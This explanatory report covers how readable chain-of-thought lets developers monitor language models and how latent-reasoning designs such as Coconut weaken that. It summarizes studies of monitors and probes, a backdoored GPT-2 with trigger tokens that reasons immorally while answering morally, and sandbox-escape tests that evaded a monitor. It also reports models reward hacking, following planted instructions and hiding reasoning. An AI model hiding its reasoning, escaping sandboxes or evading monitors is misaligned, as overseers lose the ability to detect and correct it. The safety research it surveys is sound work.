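A developer can read a model's written reasoning while the model works, and can stop the model if the text shows that it is about to do something harmful. If continuous thoughts replace the text, the developer has to decode the thoughts, probe the model's activations, or judge the model by its actions and answers alone. How much information the developer loses depends on how much the written reasoning revealed.

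### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that developers should try to preserve readable reasoning. They describe an automated monitor, often another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages for developers to block or review. In tests, models that cheated on a task or obeyed instructions planted in a web page often wrote that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

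They give two reasons to expect this. The first is necessity. A long enough chain of dependent steps doesn't fit in a single pass, so the model has to write some of it down. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity gives the stronger protection, because a model that learned to suppress this habit would still struggle to do long reasoning without the text as working memory. But necessity only protects against harms that take a lot of reasoning, such as a sabotage plan that has to avoid detection.

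A company usually trains a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless. If it rewards only those answers, the reasoning text is under much less pressure to look good, so it can reveal intentions that don't show in the answer. The text stays readable because the model learned from human writing and tends to use words as people do.

Coconut's thoughts are under no direct pressure to look good either, but nothing in Coconut's loss keeps them readable.

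Korbak and colleagues name Coconut as an example of an architecture that could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, but they don't propose a ban. Under their proposal, a company that goes ahead with an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored would explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. They leave open whether a hybrid of written and latent reasoning could keep enough of the process visible.

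### What the loop removes

When a model reasons in text, the monitor reads the same tokens that the model's next pass takes as input. If the model writes "740" while working out 37 × 24, the first layer at the next position receives only the embedding of "740". Changing the token to "750" would change what the model calculates with. The text is therefore a complete record of what has passed from the top of the network back to the bottom, even if the monitor misunderstands it.

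Projecting a fed-back state onto the vocabulary may give the token "740", but the model's next pass takes the whole vector as input, not the decoded token. Changing that token to "750" would have no effect on the model.

When a model feeds its final hidden states back as inputs, a monitor no longer has a record that is both complete and short enough to read. A short list of a state's top tokens leaves out most of its content, and the full list has 50,257 entries for GPT-2. Feeding back a mixture of token embeddings instead partly solves this problem, because the mixture's weights fully determine the next input. If one token has 96% of the weight, most of that input is easy to read, although the small weights could still matter.

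The fed-back states are deterministic, so an investigator who has the model and the question can still recover them by rerunning the model, but understanding them is difficult.

### What written reasoning already hides

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A model may leave out something that influenced its answer, or write a justification for an answer it reached in another way. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend monitoring the reasoning only alongside other safeguards.

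The key-value cache is also hidden from a monitor that reads only the text, with or without the loop. The cache is far larger than a single continuous thought, so one could object that the loop just adds a small hidden channel to a model that already has a large one.

But the cache carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. A 12-layer model could keep a plan in its cache while it writes a thousand harmless words, but any chain of computation that doesn't pass through the tokens is at most 12 layers long. To develop the plan further, the model has to pass something through its words, perhaps in a form the monitor doesn't recognize. With six continuous thoughts, the same model can run 84 layers in sequence without writing anything. The objection shows that written reasoning is an incomplete view, but the loop removes a limit on how much reasoning can go unwritten.

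Current models may not do much of their reasoning in fed-back states. Coconut's answers on the logic problems hardly depend on these states, so the states can't be hiding much of the reasoning behind those answers. The states still replace text that a monitor could have read.

### Detecting when a model uses a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) directly compared written and latent reasoning by giving both kinds of model something to hide and testing how well monitors found it. They used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and two reason in latent states, one using CODI and the other SIM-CoT, which adds a text decoder for each thought during training.

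The behaviour they wanted to detect was reliance on a hint. They added a sentence to the question in which the user suggests an answer, which was always the correct one. They ran the model with and without this sentence and counted it as relying on the hint if

answer with hint ≠ answer without hint, and answer with hint = hint.

The monitor is given only the run with the hint. If the model answers 60 and the hint was 60, the monitor has to determine whether the model would have reached 60 anyway. This would be too easy with wrong hints, because the latent models give a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 1% of the time in mathematics and less than 10% in the question-answering task. An answer that matched a wrong hint would almost always mean that the model had used the hint.

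Ferreira and colleagues used three main types of monitor. The first was a language model that reads text. They either fine-tuned it on labelled examples or, for written reasoning only, prompted Qwen3-14B to judge whether the hint had steered the answer. The second was a fine-tuned language model that also reads decoded thoughts, either as the top ten tokens for each thought or as text from SIM-CoT's decoder. The third was a probe on activations from several layers at the answer's tokens.

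They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of reliance than to a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the averages. The monitors had trained on the same kinds of problem as those in GSM8k and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions. SVAMP and SIQA, which asks about social situations, were new to them. The GSM8k and ECQA scores are calculated from the scores on the new sets and the reported changes, so they could be off by about 0.01.

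| Model and what the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer: text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immediate answer: activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps: text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps: activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI: answer and top tokens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
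| CODI: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT: answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT: answer and top tokens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT: answer and decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT: activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

For comparison, a rule that flags every answer that matches the hint scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on the two new sets.

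### Contradictions in the written steps

The written steps help in mathematics because they often contradict the answer. In one example, the model's last equation gave 80, but it answered 60. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others.

On ECQA, the equivalent sign is an explanation that doesn't mention the chosen option. One explanation said that people usually use a comforter in the bedroom, after which the model chose "living room". This happened in only 26% of the cases with reliance, because a model can usually write something plausible in support of the suggested option, and in 7% of those without. To check that the text monitor depended on contradictions, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the explanation in every case of reliance with one from a random question. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

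On GSM8k, adding the top decoded tokens raised the monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both latent models, close to the 0.92 for written steps. The tokens often included numbers from the correct calculation, which the monitor could compare with the answer. On SVAMP, also a mathematics dataset, the top tokens added only 0.02 for CODI and 0.01 for SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring transfers well in mathematics, which is true of most of the monitors but much less so of those that depend on decoded thoughts.

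SIM-CoT's own decoder was less useful. In one problem, a boy delivers 600 newspapers to three districts, 198 to the first and 209 to the third. The model gave the hinted answer for the second district, 193, while the decoder produced equations such as "1980-198=1710", which is incorrect. On ECQA, neither the decoder nor the top tokens helped the monitor much. The decoder wrote much the same phrase about "people" for every thought, and the top tokens were mostly fragments or vague words such as "typically".

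A practical advantage of written text is that a monitor can use it without special training. Given only a prompt and the written steps, Qwen3-14B scored 0.87 on SVAMP. CODI's probe got the same score, but it had to be trained on examples already labelled as showing reliance or not. In a real system, nobody has such labels for a behaviour they don't yet know about.

### Where the probes work

Probes gave the highest scores in most cases, including 0.91 for CODI on ECQA, compared with 0.81 for written reasoning. CODI's advantage did not carry over to SIQA, so the ECQA scores alone don't show that latent reasoning is easier to monitor. On SIQA, the probe for CODI fell by 0.17 to 0.74, while the probe for written reasoning fell by only 0.05 to 0.76. SIM-CoT's probe fell by 0.25 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. The probe for the model that answers immediately did best, at 0.88.

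These probes read the activations at the answer, after the thoughts are over, so their success doesn't show that a monitor can interpret the thoughts. They also read too late to spot a plan while the model is still forming it. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, monitors that read the text mostly did better than probes on written steps for GSM8k, while probes did better on the latent models. On ECQA, probes had some advantage, but the scores were generally lower.

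Other research has found that CODI can answer multiple-choice questions equally well without its thoughts. If the same is true of these models, their thoughts on ECQA may have contained little for a monitor to find, which Ferreira and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for the weak signal. The mathematics results are therefore more informative about the loop.

### What hint training limits

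The models didn't all rely on hints. On GSM8k, adding the correct answer to the question lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7% and SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%, so the extra sentence seems to have confused them. The same hint raised the accuracy of the model that answers immediately from 25.5% to 47.5%. Comparing monitors across these models would therefore have mixed up how often a model relied on the hint with how visible that reliance was.

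Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model to use hints and saved versions at different stages, so they could compare models that relied on hints equally often. By the end, all four scored above 90% with a hint, and their accuracy without one had hardly changed. Matching the models this way makes the comparison fairer, but they relied on hints because they were trained to. In the mathematics training, 80% of the examples had a correct hint and none had a wrong one, so copying a hint always gave the right answer.

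This may have made the contradictions more common. The model counts as relying on a hint only if it is wrong without the hint and right with it. If the hint doesn't affect the model's working, the working still leads to the wrong number, and the model then copies the right one from the hint. A model that had learned to follow hints in some other way might change its working to fit the hint, leaving fewer contradictions.

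Using only correct hints creates another problem. Once a model copies nearly every hint, a case counts as reliance almost exactly when the model couldn't have solved the problem by itself. A monitor could then score well by recognizing hard problems, without detecting how the model used the hint. The results for the model that answers immediately fit this explanation, since its text monitor scored 0.87 on both mathematics sets with only the question and the answer to read. Adding wrong hints, or matching cases of reliance with equally hard problems, would help separate detecting hint use from recognizing hard problems.

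The study also covers only one small model and one fairly harmless behaviour. It shows that removing the text doesn't always make this behaviour harder to detect, provided the monitor has access to the model's internals and was trained on suitable examples. Probes may become less reliable if developers train models against them.

### Planted misbehaviour in a Coconut model

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested a behaviour closer to the one that worries safety researchers, in which a model reasons harmfully but gives a harmless answer. He started from 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each scenario, he used GPT-4o to write five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning, then trained GPT-2 on this data with Coconut's curriculum.

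Two special tokens controlled the planted behaviour. One, the arming trigger, went with immoral reasoning in the training data. The other, the release trigger, allowed an immoral answer, but only if the arming trigger was also present. On 1,000 test scenarios the results were:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral answers in testing, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2 |
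| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7 |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4 |

The model with only the arming trigger is the interesting case, because its answers look almost the same as those of the model with no trigger. Ramjee trained probes to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether the same probes could tell the arming trigger alone from no trigger. He used a separate probe for each of the six thoughts:

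| Thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training comparison, % | 97.2 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy when answers look alike, % | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral in its first thoughts and then suppresses it, and that monitors should focus on early thoughts. In a plot of four scenarios, the thoughts when only the arming trigger was present did start near those with both triggers and move towards those with no trigger.

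A simpler explanation is that the probes detect the arming trigger. The comparisons were chosen so that the release trigger couldn't give the answer away, but the two sides of each comparison still differ by the arming trigger, and the first thought can attend to that token in the prompt. A probe could therefore reach 89.4% even if the thoughts contained no immoral reasoning. One control would be a third token that the model sees equally often in training but that goes with moral reasoning. If the probes also flagged thoughts that followed this token, they would be detecting triggers in general.

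The immoral answers don't show that the latent thoughts carried the behaviour either, because the model can read both triggers directly when it writes its answer. Ramjee attributes the answers to the state of the latent reasoning, but he didn't test this by moving thoughts from one prompt to another. Such a test would show that the thoughts carried the behaviour if a model given only the release trigger answered immorally after receiving thoughts from an armed prompt.

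The decline across the six thoughts is more suggestive. The sixth thought still distinguishes the prompts with 88.7% accuracy when their answers will differ, but does little better than chance when the answers will be the same. This fits Ramjee's view that later thoughts mostly reflect the upcoming answer. But the sixth thought could also encode the arming trigger differently when the release trigger is absent, in which case a probe trained on prompts without the release trigger might still detect the arming trigger.

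### Unwritten reasoning without the loop

A model can carry out several reasoning steps in the layers of a single pass, without writing them out or feeding its final states back, and better models seem to fit in more steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

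The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

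Korbak and colleagues expected something like this. As models do more within each forward pass, fewer dangerous tasks require them to write out their reasoning, so the necessity argument gets weaker even if nobody adopts continuous thoughts. But the depth of a single pass still limits how much standard transformers can reason without writing.

Another of the institute's tests shows what a monitor can miss when it sees only a model's actions. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the real attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the researchers used a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the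 most complex actions. The test didn't measure latent reasoning, but a monitor that can't read a model's reasoning would be similarly limited. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise found that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

### Whether deployed models use the loop

The closest publicly reported design in a frontier model is in Astra, and it isn't Coconut's loop. On September 3, 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, which means running some layers more than once in the same pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer model that goes through its second and third layers three times:

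1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

The pass is now eight layers deep, but unlike a latent step in Coconut, it still ends by choosing a token that a monitor can read. Repeating layers many times could hide as much reasoning as a long run of continuous thoughts, so the number of unreadable layers matters more for monitoring than which design adds them.

By that measure, Astra's loop appears to be short. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, a model with as many layers as GPT-4 would reach that limit with a single full latent step, so Astra can't be using long runs of continuous thoughts unless it has far fewer layers than GPT-4.

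Some safety researchers objected anyway. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, called recurrent depth an apparent violation of one of the industry's few red lines. Others told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They also pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

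Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring may become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that the looped layers made Astra harder to monitor. According to a summary published with the Chinese translation of his essay, 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Astra's system card reports that its reasoning has become less monitorable, but no evidence connects this to the loop. He thinks a stronger model may simply make fewer mistakes and so need to write out less of its reasoning.

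吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar techniques, which doesn't mean that either has deployed them. None of this September 2026 coverage identifies a deployed frontier model that feeds its final hidden states back as inputs in place of tokens. Such a model could still exist, because companies keep many details of their architectures private.
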